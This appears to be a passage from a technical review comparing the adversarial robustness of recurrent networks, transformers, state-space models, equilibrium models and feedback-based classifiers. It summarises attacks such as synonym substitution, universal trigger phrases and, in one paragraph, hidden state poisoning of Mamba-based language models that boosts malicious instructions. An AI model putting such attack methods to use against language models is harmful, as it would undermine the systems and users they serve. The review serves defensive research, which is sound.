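DNA specifies each amino acid of a protein with three letters, and several triplets can specify the same one, so these triplets are stricter synonyms than words are. In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) trained an LSTM to tell stretches of mouse genes from copies in which half the letters had been changed at random. They then attacked it by swapping only equivalent triplets, which left the protein unchanged. Changing 9–10% of the letters reduced the LSTM's accuracy from 94.6% to 8.9%. However,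 species use some equivalent triplets more often than others, so the swaps may remove real evidence that a sequence comes from a mouse.

Adversarial changes to malware must likewise leave the program working. Rosenberg and colleagues studied recurrent classifiers that read the sequence of requests a program makes to the operating system. An attacker can swap a request common in malware for a less suspicious one that does the same job. The researchers' defence, sequence squeezing, groups similar requests and replaces each with a common representative, so that such a swap has no effect. This and related defences cut the success rate of an attack from 99.9% to 15%.

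They argued that adaptive attacks are harder here than on images, because the attacker has to keep the program working. A better attack may still exist, though, and many image defences with similar results later failed. Adversarial training also helped somewhat in Kuleshov and colleagues' gene test, where it raised the LSTM's accuracy under attack from 8.9% to 33.9% without lowering its accuracy on ordinary sequences.

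### Recurrent networks compared with other designs

If recurrence caused the weakness, networks without it should do better under the same attack. Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to attack an LSTM, a convolutional network and BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large body of text. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack, with the share of words changed in brackets.

| Texts | Convolutional | LSTM | BERT |
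|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 78.0% → 2.8% (14.3%) | 80.7% → 3.1% (14.9%) | 86.0% → 11.5% (16.7%) |
| Long film reviews | 89.2% → 0.0% (3.5%) | 89.8% → 0.3% (5.1%) | 90.9% → 13.6% (6.1%) |
| Business reviews | 93.8% → 1.1% (8.3%) | 96.0% → 2.1% (10.6%) | 97.0% → 6.6% (13.9%) |
| News topics | 91.5% → 1.5% (15.2%) | 91.3% → 3.8% (18.6%) | 94.2% → 12.5% (22.0%) |

The LSTM was slightly harder to fool than the convolutional network on all four collections, so recurrence does not seem to be the main problem. Kuleshov and colleagues found no consistent difference. Their attack left an LSTM with 33.19% accuracy on business reviews and a word-based convolutional network with 34.48%. On spam, the LSTM did worse, with 39.8% against the convolutional network's 64.5%.

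BERT was consistently more robust, but this could be due to its pretraining rather than its architecture. To check, Hsieh and colleagues included a smaller version of BERT without pretraining. All of their attacks replaced one word in each of 100 reviews that every model had classified correctly.

| One-word attack | LSTM | BERT | BERT without earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1% |
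| Synonym from a list | 27% | 6% | 15% |
| Word the network attends to most, replaced with any word | 62% | 17% | 35% |
| Most influential word, replaced with any word | 79% | 52% | 53% |

The LSTM was the easiest to fool, even compared with the version without pretraining, which was less accurate on ordinary reviews. The synonym attack is the fairest comparison, because attacks that allow any word often change the review's meaning. The difference under the synonym attack was 12 points on only 100 reviews, so it could partly be chance.

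Hsieh and colleagues also proposed a reason for the difference. Changing one word in a recurrent network's input alters every later state. A transformer computes each word's new representation as a weighted average over all the words, and changing one word directly affects only one of the scores that determine those weights. The researchers proved that if the words are represented by vectors of $d$ values spread evenly in every direction, the average change in such a score is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt d$. In their tests, a one-word attack changed the LSTM's internal representations by an average of 83% of their original length, and BERT's by 56%.

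This is only a partial explanation. The theorem covers the attention scores, but the altered word also enters the average directly. A change to many states need not change the answer, since a network that forgets gradually loses the effect of an early word. The larger change in the LSTM might therefore reflect its general sensitivity more than anything specific to recurrence.

### What certificates can guarantee

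Researchers have used interval bound propagation to certify text classifiers against word substitutions. They start with a list of allowed substitutes for each word and find the lowest and highest value that each number in the word's representation can take. From these they compute lower and upper bounds on every number in the network, step by step, through to the final scores. If the lower bound on the correct label's score is above the upper bound on every other label's score, no combination of allowed substitutes can make the network misclassify the text.

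Interval bounds cover an enormous number of texts in one calculation, but they are often much too wide. In an LSTM, the same word determines both the new content and how much of it the gate lets into memory. Suppose one synonym gives content of $-1$ with the gate at 0.2, and another gives $+1$ with the gate at 0.9. The amount added to memory is either $-0.2$ or $+0.9$. Interval bounds treat gate and content as independent, so they allow anything from $-0.9$ to $+0.9$. Errors like this can build up at every step, which makes long sequences harder to certify.

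Researchers therefore train networks to keep these bounds narrow. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues reported 75% accuracy under attack on film reviews with such training, compared with 8% for ordinary training. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, point out that this training lowers accuracy on ordinary text and does not protect against every kind of attack. A certificate for a list of synonyms does not cover misspellings or rephrased sentences.

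Randomised smoothing, which gives certificates for noisy images, is hard to apply to discrete sequences. Its usual guarantee covers only perturbations whose total length is below a limit. Rosenberg and colleagues left it out because that measure makes little sense for a list of program requests.

Deka and colleagues tried to prove the opposite, that an adversarial perturbation must exist. Part of their condition is that two slightly different states keep moving apart even after the attack stops. For a simple tanh network with state weights $W$, they derived a sufficient test, which every unit $i$ has to pass in every possible state:

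$$\cosh^2(z_i)+\sum_{j\ne i}|W_{ij}|<W_{ii}$$

Here $z_i$ is the total input to the unit. But no network can pass this test. Since each entry of the state can be anywhere between $-1$ and $1$, some state makes $|z_i|$ at least $|W_{ii}|$. The first term is then at least $1+W_{ii}^2$, which is always greater than $W_{ii}$. The test therefore can't show that any such network is vulnerable, and the evidence of vulnerability comes from the attacks.

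### Reliance on a few telling words

Nguyen and colleagues' explanation predicts that a recurrent classifier will be confident about a meaningless sequence if it contains the right details. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found this in networks that read text with LSTMs. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly removes the least important word as long as the network's answer stays the same. Often only one or two words were left. For a network that answered questions about a passage, they reduced "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The network gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

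These reduced questions are the closest equivalent in text to fooling images. The network still received the passage, which may have contained only one likely answer, so keeping the same answer was not necessarily wrong. But a question that no longer made sense did not justify higher confidence.

Some datasets let a classifier do well by relying on shortcuts. In natural language inference, a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. It was right about 67% of the time on one standard collection and 53% on another, compared with about a third for guessing. The people who wrote the sentences had often used words like "nobody" to create a contradiction. The classifier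 was not recurrent, so this result shows that the data contain a shortcut but not that LSTMs use it.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues searched for short phrases that cause errors when added to almost any input. On inference pairs where the second sentence followed from the first, adding a single word such as "nobody" reduced accuracy from about 90% to below 1%. The affected networks included one built from LSTMs. The added word is easy to see and can change what the sentence means, so these are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, but they show that one word can outweigh the rest of the input.

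Trigger phrases also work on networks other than the one they were made for. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) used an LSTM trained on film reviews to make phrases that read more naturally. The same phrases lowered BERT's accuracy by 14% to 51%, and lowered the accuracy of an LSTM trained on a different collection of reviews by 18% to 34%. The phrases' effect must therefore come at least partly from the task rather than from one network's training.

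Reliance on a few details explains more about errors in text than in images, where it did not explain why tiny changes were enough to cause an error. In text, replacing one word can remove a detail completely. For example, an LSTM's training data may include "terrible" in thousands of negative reviews but "horrific" in only a few. The words are nearly equivalent to a reader, but if the network has learned separately how strongly each one indicates a negative review, an attacker who replaces "terrible" with "horrific" removes much of the network's evidence.

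In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) also found that BERT and its relatives spread their attention over more words than other networks, which often focused on a few keywords. They suggested this as a reason BERT is harder to fool with examples made for other models. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' view, but BERT's training on other text is an equally good explanation.

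### Real patterns or accidents of the training data

No one appears to have repeated Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment on a recurrent network. The recent repetitions by Crawford, Mouton and their colleagues used photographs and medical images. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues state that non-robust features cause adversarial examples in text, but they rely on the image results. They added a layer to BERT that limits how much information reaches the classifier, which raised its accuracy on long film reviews under the TextFooler attack from 0.8% to 52.2%. However, removing information could help for several reasons, and BERT is not recurrent.

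Kuleshov and colleagues proposed a different explanation that is specific to discrete inputs. If a vocabulary is large, some words will appear more often in one class purely by chance, even though they say nothing about the class. Suppose the training data contain $D$ words in total, and each of $V$ uninformative words makes up a share of at most $p$. The expected number of words that seem to favour a given class by more than $\gamma$, measured in log-odds, is then at least

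$$V\Big(1-\Phi(\gamma/\sigma)\Big),\qquad \sigma^2=\frac1D\Big(\frac1p-1\Big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. For example, with 10,000 uninformative words that each appear about 25 times, $\sigma$ is about 0.2. At least 60 or so of them will then seem to make one class more than 1.6 times as likely. If an attacker can swap ten such words into a review, and the classifier simply adds up the evidence, the odds change by a factor of almost 150.

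This combines small effects as Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument does, but the patterns are accidental and, unlike the fragile patterns in photographs, would not help to classify new texts. Kuleshov and colleagues accept that real patterns also play a part. For instance, "awfully" appears in both "awfully great" and "awfully bad" but may still be more common in one class.

If chance correlations were the main cause, more training data should help a lot, because $\sigma$ shrinks as words become more frequent. Jin and colleagues' results show little sign of this. They had to change 14.9% of the words to fool an LSTM trained on 9,000 short film reviews, but only 10.6% to fool one trained on 560,000 business reviews. The comparison is rough because the business reviews were longer, and even a large collection contains rare words that an attacker can use.

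Transfer between networks doesn't settle the question, because networks trained on the same data can learn the same chance correlations. Yuan and colleagues tested one synonym attack on news articles and found that, of the examples that fooled one LSTM, 44.8% also fooled another LSTM, 35.3% fooled a convolutional network, and 19.0% fooled a model from the BERT family. Whether the input was split into letters, parts of words or whole words affected transfer more than whether the network was recurrent. Some word swaps fooled all 63 models, and Yuan and colleagues attributed these swaps to bias in the training data. A better test would be to train two LSTMs on separate halves of a dataset, as Szegedy and colleagues did with digit classifiers. Attacks that exploited chance correlations in one half would seldom transfer to the network trained on the other.

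The relabelling experiment could also distinguish between the two explanations. If an LSTM trained on attacked reviews with reversed labels classified most ordinary reviews correctly, the substituted words would have to contain real evidence about the class, because chance patterns in the first training set could not produce that result.

The evidence on linearity is also mixed. Carlini and Wagner found that a single gradient step could cause errors in DeepSpeech's transcription but could not make it produce a chosen phrase. That took many small steps, which they attributed to nonlinearity in the sound processing and in the repeated LSTM steps. An attack on a nearly linear network should not need so many. But producing an exact phrase is much harder than causing any error, so this is only moderate evidence against the linear explanation.

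### Generative recurrent classifiers

A recurrent network can also classify text by modelling the text itself. Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues (2017), in *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict each word of a document from the previous words and the label:

$$p(x|y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t|x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},y)$$

They chose the label by Bayes' rule, and compared these classifiers with an LSTM trained only to predict the label.

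| Texts | Discriminative LSTM | Generative, separate LSTM per class | Generative, shared LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 92.1% | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| Business reviews, two classes | 92.6% | 90.0% | 88.2% |
| Business reviews, five classes | 59.6% | 51.9% | 52.7% |
| Encyclopedia topics | 98.7% | 94.8% | 95.4% |

The discriminative LSTM was more accurate on all the full datasets, but the shared generative LSTM usually did better with 5 to 1,000 training examples per class. The generative LSTM was also much better at learning one class at a time. When the researchers introduced the four news topics in turn, it reached 90.2% accuracy, while the discriminative LSTM reached only 40.5% because it forgot the earlier topics. One would expect this if a discriminative classifier learns only the differences between the classes in its current training data.

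Yogatama and colleagues also trained the generative LSTM on three of the four news topics and computed $p(x)$ for articles on all four. Articles on the omitted topic tended to get lower values. This is more encouraging than Nalisnick and colleagues' results for photographs. But articles on an unfamiliar topic contain many unfamiliar words, whereas an attacker can choose substitutes to which the model assigns high probability.

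They did not attack their classifiers, and there are reasons to doubt that the generative version would resist. The log-odds between two labels are a sum with one term per word:

$$\log\frac{p(x|+)}{p(x|-)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p(x_t|x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},+)}{p(x_t|x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},-)}$$

Small changes to many terms can therefore add up, as they did in the earlier example of a network that sums weak evidence over 100 steps. In an LSTM, replacing a word can also change all the later terms, because the new word becomes part of their context.

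The nearest direct evidence comes from naive Bayes, a much simpler generative classifier that treats words as independent once the label is known. Kuleshov and colleagues' attack reduced its accuracy from 88.01% to 44.50% on business reviews and from 97.1% to 15.1% on spam. On genes it did as badly as the LSTM after about half as many changes. Naive Bayes responds linearly to the words in a text, so these results fit the linear explanation and may not apply to a generative LSTM.

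In the same experiments, Kuleshov and colleagues accepted a change only if a separate language model gave the altered text nearly the same probability as the original. The attacks still succeeded, which suggests that a check on $p(x)$ might not catch them.

Later work mostly extends the comparison in other directions. *Latent-Variable Generative Models for Data-Efficient Text Classification* (2019) starts from essentially the same two LSTM classifiers and adds hidden variables to the generative one. *Post-Training Quantization of Generative and Discriminative LSTM Text Classifiers* (2025) compares the two kinds when their weights are stored with less precision. *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025) repeats the comparison with transformers.

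### State-space models

In 2024, *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* tested whether adversarial training protects state-space models as it does image networks. Models built only from state-space layers gained little. Adding attention improved the balance between robustness and ordinary accuracy, but also made the networks overfit to the attacks used in training.

Anand and Pappas, who linked the accuracy of state-space forecasters to their nearly linear response, also proved that the model they studied, SpaceTime, can represent the Kalman predictor when each value in the data depends linearly on earlier values plus noise. The Kalman predictor is the best possible forecaster for such data and is a weighted sum of past values, so a model can be both ideally accurate and linear in this setting. It can then be vulnerable without having learned anything wrong about the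 data, much like the best classifier in Tsipras and colleagues' task.

A direct comparison with a transformer suggests that Mamba may be more sensitive to small changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) attacked both with the fast gradient sign method and measured their average squared forecasting error:

| Budget | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
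| No attack | 0.00184 | 0.00183 |
| 0.01 | 0.00284 | 0.00194 |
| 0.05 | 0.01133 | 0.00252 |
| 0.1 | 0.03138 | 0.00341 |

At the largest attack budget, Mamba's error rose to 17 times its original level, and the transformer's to just under twice. Random noise also harmed Mamba more, so the difference was not limited to attacks. The researchers declined to call the transformer more robust because neither model could usefully predict market returns. A model that gives nearly the same forecast for every input would also look stable in this test.

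Transformers do not seem to share Mamba's weakness to inserted text that overwrites its state. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* found that such text, even without optimisation, made Mamba much worse at finding information in long documents. It did not do the same to transformers, which can still access the earlier words directly. Similar text also made other malicious instructions more effective against Jamba-1.7-Mini, which combines Mamba and transformer layers. The cause here seems to be recurrence, because the model has to keep all its information about earlier text in a state that later input can erase. But this failure differs from the one in image classifiers, which does not depend on erasing stored information.

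## Tests on networks that revise their answer over repeated passes

Most image classifiers are feedforward, meaning the image goes through the layers once and the network never compares its answer with the picture. In *Adversarial red flag*, Piekniewski argues that this design causes adversarial examples. He doubts that adversarial training can solve the problem, because the space of images almost certainly contains far more adversarial inputs than ordinary ones. He and his colleagues proposed a fully recurrent design for vision, built from associative memories.

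The main reason to take this idea seriously is that the brain's visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than feedforward ones, and small changes to a picture rarely fool people. But brains differ from image classifiers in many other ways, and Goodfellow and colleagues easily fooled a deep Boltzmann machine, which is both generative and recurrent. Repetition alone shouldn't help much if the altered image feeds into every pass. To help, the feedback has to add something that the attacker has not corrupted, such as a model of what a typical cat looks like.

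### People who see a picture only briefly

Feedback in the brain takes time, so researchers can limit it by showing a picture briefly and then covering it. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, used this method to test whether people make the same mistakes as feedforward networks. They gave each of ten networks an extra layer that blurs a picture away from its centre, as the eye does, and then altered ImageNet pictures so that all ten would mistake one class for another, such as a cat for a dog. The perturbations changed colour values by up to 32 of their 256 levels, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. People could see the changes, but with unlimited time they would generally still have named the right animal.

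In the experiment, 38 people saw pictures for about 63 milliseconds each. Each picture was followed by ten random black-and-white patterns lasting 20 milliseconds each, and people then pressed a button to choose between two classes. As a control, the researchers added the same perturbation upside down, so that it damaged a picture about as much but no longer lined up with its contents.

| Choice | People tested | Less accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones | Less accurate on attacked pictures than with the perturbation upside down |
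|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The last column is the better test, because any visible perturbation can make a picture harder to recognise. Over all trials, the difference was significant for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05), but about a third of the people showed no such difference. The same attacks fooled two networks that weren't used to design them 57 to 89% of the time, depending on the class and condition.

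In another condition, neither answer was right. For example, people might see an airplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog" and choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs, they picked the target class significantly more than half the time. Damage alone would not favour one wrong answer over the other, so the perturbations must have contained something that human vision also associates with the target class. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' view that perturbations contain real patterns.

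The experiment is much weaker evidence about feedback, because the researchers did not vary feedback alone. A longer look also lets people move their eyes and gather more evidence, which helps with clean pictures too. Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations of why people with unlimited time resist these attacks. Feedback may make people fundamentally more robust, or people may be highly vulnerable to other perturbations and resist these ones only because they came from networks without feedback. Perturbations made on recurrent networks might help decide between the two explanations if they also fooled people who had time to look.

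### Feedback that rebuilds the input

Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, built a classifier that uses a generative model to correct its first impression:

1. The first few layers turn the image into features $h$. The remaining layers compute a score for each label, and the network records which units were active in a set of hidden variables $z$.
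2. A generative network runs backwards from the label scores and $z$ to produce features $g$, a reconstruction of $h$.
3. The network moves its features part of the way towards the reconstruction, $h\leftarrow h+\eta(g-h)$, with $\eta=0.1$ on CIFAR-10.
4. It runs forward again from the new features, and repeats the cycle.

This loop reconstructs the features from the current scores, whereas Schott and colleagues' analysis by synthesis compared the image with every class. A confident wrong answer on the first pass could therefore pull the features further towards the wrong class.

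The derivation of the network also brings back an earlier problem. Huang and colleagues assume that the features $g_y$ generated for each label $y$ have the same length. The log-likelihood of $h$ then simplifies to

$$-\frac{\|h-g_y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{g_y^\top h}{\sigma^2}+\text{a constant that is the same for every label}$$

Once $z$ is fixed, each label's score is therefore a weighted sum of the features plus a term that does not depend on $h$. Small changes can add up in this sum, as they did in the generative classifier with bell curves. The generated features may be better weights than those an ordinary classifier learns, but the generative model does not guarantee that they are.

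The table gives the accuracy of this feedback network and an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 images with adversarial perturbations of up to 8/255. Both had adversarial training, and the feedback network ran for two cycles.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Feedback, last pass | Feedback, average of all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.09% | 78.68% | 80.27% |
| Gradient attack on the first pass | 42.31% | 48.90% | 48.72% |
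| Gradient attack through all passes | 42.31% | 49.35% | 55.02% |
| Attack through all passes, gradients estimated from outputs | 66.61% | 51.46% | 58.83% |

Under the strongest attack on each, feedback raised robust accuracy by 6.6 points. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the gain was at most 2.5 points.

The attack through all passes differentiated through the whole loop, but only approximately, because two of the network's operations have no usable derivative. When the network's answer was the average of all passes, this attack was six points weaker than one aimed only at the first pass. An attack on the answer the network gives should be stronger, so the approximate gradients were probably poor. The last row of the table supports this. On the ordinary network, estimating gradients from outputs was much less effective than computing them, but on the last pass of the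 feedback network it was nearly as effective. A better attack might remove much of the 6.6 points.

Training may also explain part of the gain. Huang and colleagues trained the feedback network with an extra loss that pushed the features it generated from an attacked image towards those of the clean original. This loss could make the forward layers more robust even without feedback at test time.

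In a test without adversarial training, the feedback network corrected some of its mistakes from one pass to the next. But the attack targeted the first pass, so later passes would probably have made fewer mistakes even if they were just as easy to fool when targeted directly.

Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, made a cleaner comparison by adding feedback to two finished ImageNet classifiers, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. They followed predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience that each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below and uses the errors to correct itself. They left the forward weights unchanged and trained only the feedback weights, to reconstruct each layer from the one above. The activity $e_n$ of layer $n$ then changes at each pass $t$:

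$$e_n(t+1)=\beta W_n e_{n-1}(t+1)+\lambda d_n(t)+(1-\beta-\lambda)e_n(t)-\alpha\nabla\epsilon_{n-1}(t)$$

The first term is the usual forward signal, where $W_n$ is the layer's forward computation. The second is the prediction $d_n$ from the layer above, and the third keeps some of the current activity. The last term adjusts the layer to reduce $\epsilon_{n-1}$, its error in predicting the layer below. By default, the forward signal has a weight of 0.8 and the prediction from above has a weight of 0.1. The same image feeds into every pass.

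Before the feedback starts, each network is identical to the original classifier, so any later difference comes from the feedback. With heavy random noise, 15 passes raised EfficientNetB0's accuracy from 17.03% to 23.59%. Accuracy fell from 57.66% to 56.24% with milder noise, and from 77.29% to 75.35% on clean images.

Choksi and colleagues tested adversarial attacks on 1,000 images that each network classified correctly at every pass. On average, attacks aimed at a particular wrong class succeeded less often as the number of passes grew, though not at every perturbation size. The attacker needed only a slightly larger perturbation to succeed, and the researchers acknowledged that their networks remained far less robust than the best defences. They counted an attack as successful only if it produced the chosen class, so these results don't give a robust accuracy, which also counts other errors.

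An exact gradient attack on this loop needs second derivatives, because each pass already computes a gradient. The researchers also ran HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the network's answers, and found a similar improvement. Gradient masking therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gain, although this test covered only 100 images and one of the two networks.

A poor baseline can also make feedback look useful. Wen and colleagues reported that their predictive-coding classifier's accuracy on clean images rose from 60% to over 70% with more passes. Choksi and colleagues reran the classifier and raised the accuracy of the version without feedback from about 60% to 70% with better training settings, then to 72% by adding a standard normalisation step. This was about the same as the recurrent version's accuracy.

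### Networks that run until they settle

An equilibrium model applies the same layer to an image $x$ repeatedly until its state $z$ stops changing, so that

$$z^*=f(z^*;x)$$

Altering an image moves the final state of a deep equilibrium model, so the model can be fooled even though that state attracts nearby states. Researchers had expected this attraction to make the model resist small perturbations. In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, Yang, Pang and Liu (2023) tested a model with ordinary training that classified 92.53% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. A ten-step projected gradient descent attack reduced its accuracy to 0%.

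Some equilibrium models had seemed more robust than this. According to *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024), earlier studies had attacked them with inexact gradients, which raised concerns about gradient masking. The problem comes from a shortcut that saves memory. Instead of differentiating through every pass, programmers usually differentiate the equation for the final state:

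$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}=\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big)\Big(I-\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial L}{\partial z^*}$$

This gradient is exact only if the state has stopped changing. Suppose a model has two units that both start at zero. The first updates by $z_1\leftarrow0.99z_1+x$ and the second by $z_2\leftarrow x$, and the output is $z_1-20z_2$. If the model ran until it settled, $z_1$ would reach $100x$ and the output would be $80x$. If it stops after eight passes, $z_1$ is only about $7.7x$ and the output is about $-12.3x$. An attacker using the formula to raise the output would therefore increase $x$, which would lower the output.

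Yang and colleagues found this failure in an adversarially trained model that stopped after eight steps. The model's state was still far from settled, and applying the layer once more would have changed it by over 75% of the new state's length.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.24% |
| Formula for the settled state, 10 steps | 79.97% |
| Formula for the settled state, 1,000 steps | 80.10% |
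| Differentiating through extra passes after the final state, 10 steps | 37.07% |
| The same, 1,000 steps | 36.39% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 5.95% |

The attack made the model slightly more accurate when it used the standard formula, and running it a hundred times longer made no difference. A researcher who used only this attack would have reported better robustness than any network on the RobustBench ranking has.

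An attack can also fail because it targets the wrong pass. Yang and colleagues tested a model that took its answer from an early pass. An attack on the final state left the model 75.25% accurate, but one that used gradients from the intermediate passes reduced its accuracy to 12.44%.

They then compared their best adversarially trained equilibrium models with ordinary networks of about the same size. Under the stronger of two attacks, the smaller equilibrium model had 47.12% robust accuracy, compared with 48.51% for a ResNet-18, and the larger one had 51.70%, compared with 52.19% for a WideResNet. Running to equilibrium therefore gave no clear advantage. The true figures for the equilibrium models may be lower, because AutoAttack was less effective against them than a simple ten-step attack, which is unusual.

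### Recovering a stored pattern

Feedback is more likely to help resist adversarial examples in associative memories that use the input only as a starting state. Krotov and Hopfield's digit classifier did not test this because it ran for only one pass. *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory* (Gaikwad, 2026) studied a version that runs for many steps, with an adversary that repeatedly corrupts the state.

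The memory has $N$ units, each $+1$ or $-1$, and stores $p$ patterns. It updates one unit at a time to match the stored patterns better, and $N$ updates make up a sweep. As in Krotov and Hopfield's model, a higher power $n$ gives close matches more influence. Before each sweep, the adversary flips a fraction $\rho$ of all the units.

Suppose each sweep corrects at least a share $\alpha$ of the wrong units on average. If $W_t$ units are wrong before round $t$, then

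$$W_{t+1}\le(1-\alpha)(W_t+\rho N),\qquad \alpha=\frac1n-\frac{2(n-1)p}{N^{n-1}}$$

The errors level off when the repairs balance the new damage, with at most $\rho N/\alpha$ wrong units just after each attack. For the network to recover, the state must also stay close enough to the pattern to be drawn back to it. If $\gamma$ is the lowest overlap at which this works, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means that half the units are wrong, the adversary may flip at most

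$$\rho\le\frac{\alpha(1-\gamma)}{2}$$

of the units per sweep. This limit follows from the proof, but the theorem itself gives the looser limit $\rho<\alpha/2$.

Gaikwad measured the actual threshold, which is the share of flipped units at which the network failed to recover in about half of 80 trials. Each trial lasted ten rounds and used random patterns, $n=3$ and a starting overlap of 0.6. The table compares the measured threshold with both limits, using $\gamma=0.6$.

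| Units | Stored patterns | Limit from the proof | Looser limit | Measured threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,250 | 6.3% | 15.7% | 16% |
| 500 | 2,500 | 5.9% | 14.7% | 14% |
| 500 | 5,000 | 5.1% | 12.7% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 6.3% | 15.7% | 18% |

In the second and third rows, the network failed at damage levels within the looser limit, so this limit did not guarantee recovery of these memories. The limit from the proof held in all four cases. The change from success to failure was abrupt. In the first row, recovery always succeeded when the adversary flipped 12% of the units and never when it flipped 19%.

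An adversary that chose the units hardest to restore did no better than one that chose more randomly. Image classifiers, by contrast, withstand random changes far better than optimised ones. But unlike Thériault's attacker, neither adversary tried to steer the state towards a particular wrong pattern, so a stronger attack may exist.

Recovering a stored pattern is also a different task from classifying a new picture. In these tests, the network had already stored the correct result, whereas a classifier has to recognise cats it has never stored. Its robustness therefore depends on whether the region of inputs that leads to "cat" also surrounds new pictures of cats. The tasks also differ in what counts as an error. If a network turned a damaged picture of one cat into a picture of another, the label would be right but the recovery would have failed.

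Gaikwad's tests on real images show how much the two tasks can differ. The method used to convert MNIST digits to black and white left them almost identical, with an average pair agreeing on about 99.9% of pixels. A trial counted as a success if 95% of pixels matched, so a network that ended on the wrong digit would usually have passed. With 1,000 of these digits in memory, the network succeeded in every trial, even with 45% of the pixels flipped. The CIFAR-10 images differed much more from one another. The network recovered nearly all of its targets when it stored ten of them. With 100 stored images and 10% of the pixels flipped, it recovered 53%, and with 1,000 it recovered none.

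### Recent designs and the source of the gains

The largest gains from repeated passes are probably due to weak testing, though generative feedback may add a few points. There is little evidence that recurrence alone works as a defence, since equilibrium models with ordinary training had no robust accuracy. A 2026 result from a network of oscillating units is the main challenge to this judgement.

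*Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024) introduced units that rotate and influence one another over several steps, and found that networks built from them resisted AutoAttack without adversarial training. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) began by training such a network on a prediction task without labels. They reported robust accuracy of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100 for perturbations of up to 8/255. Their network never trained on adversarial examples, yet its CIFAR-10 accuracy is about three points above the best RobustBench entry.

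However, Habibi and colleagues used a version of AutoAttack for randomised classifiers. It averages gradients over random draws, 20 in this case, but leaves out Square Attack, which reduced an apparently robust equilibrium model's accuracy to 5.95%. They also found that the oscillations were a key source of the measured robustness. The oscillations may have made the network robust, or they may only have made its gradients harder to use. Attacks that don't use gradients, and attacks on individual steps, would help distinguish these explanations.

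Repeated processing has made other defences look more robust than they were. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined a claim that compressing an image several times as a JPEG before classifying it improves robustness. The apparent gain came mainly from gradient masking, and an attack on a single round of compression also defeated the repeated version.

Results from networks modelled on biology are mixed. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) added a recurrent block modelled on the retina in front of a classifier. This improved robustness, but the benefit disappeared when training gradients could pass through the block. The block may have to stay fixed to work as a filter, or it may protect the classifier mainly by hiding gradients from the attacker. *Benchmarking Spiking Neural Network Learning Methods with Varying Locality* (2024)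 found that recurrent connections helped networks whose units communicate in brief pulses, but its gradient test used the one-step attack, which is weak.

*Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) compared networks that estimate motion in video. The model based on the wiring of a fly's visual system was the least robust of three under every adversarial attack. Another network, RAFT, refines its estimate over repeated passes. Going from one pass to six made little difference, but going from six to twelve substantially improved its accuracy under projected gradient descent. Extra passes also lengthen the calculation that an attacker has to differentiate, so the gain may come from a weaker attack. One way to check would be to make the perturbations against six passes and test them on twelve.
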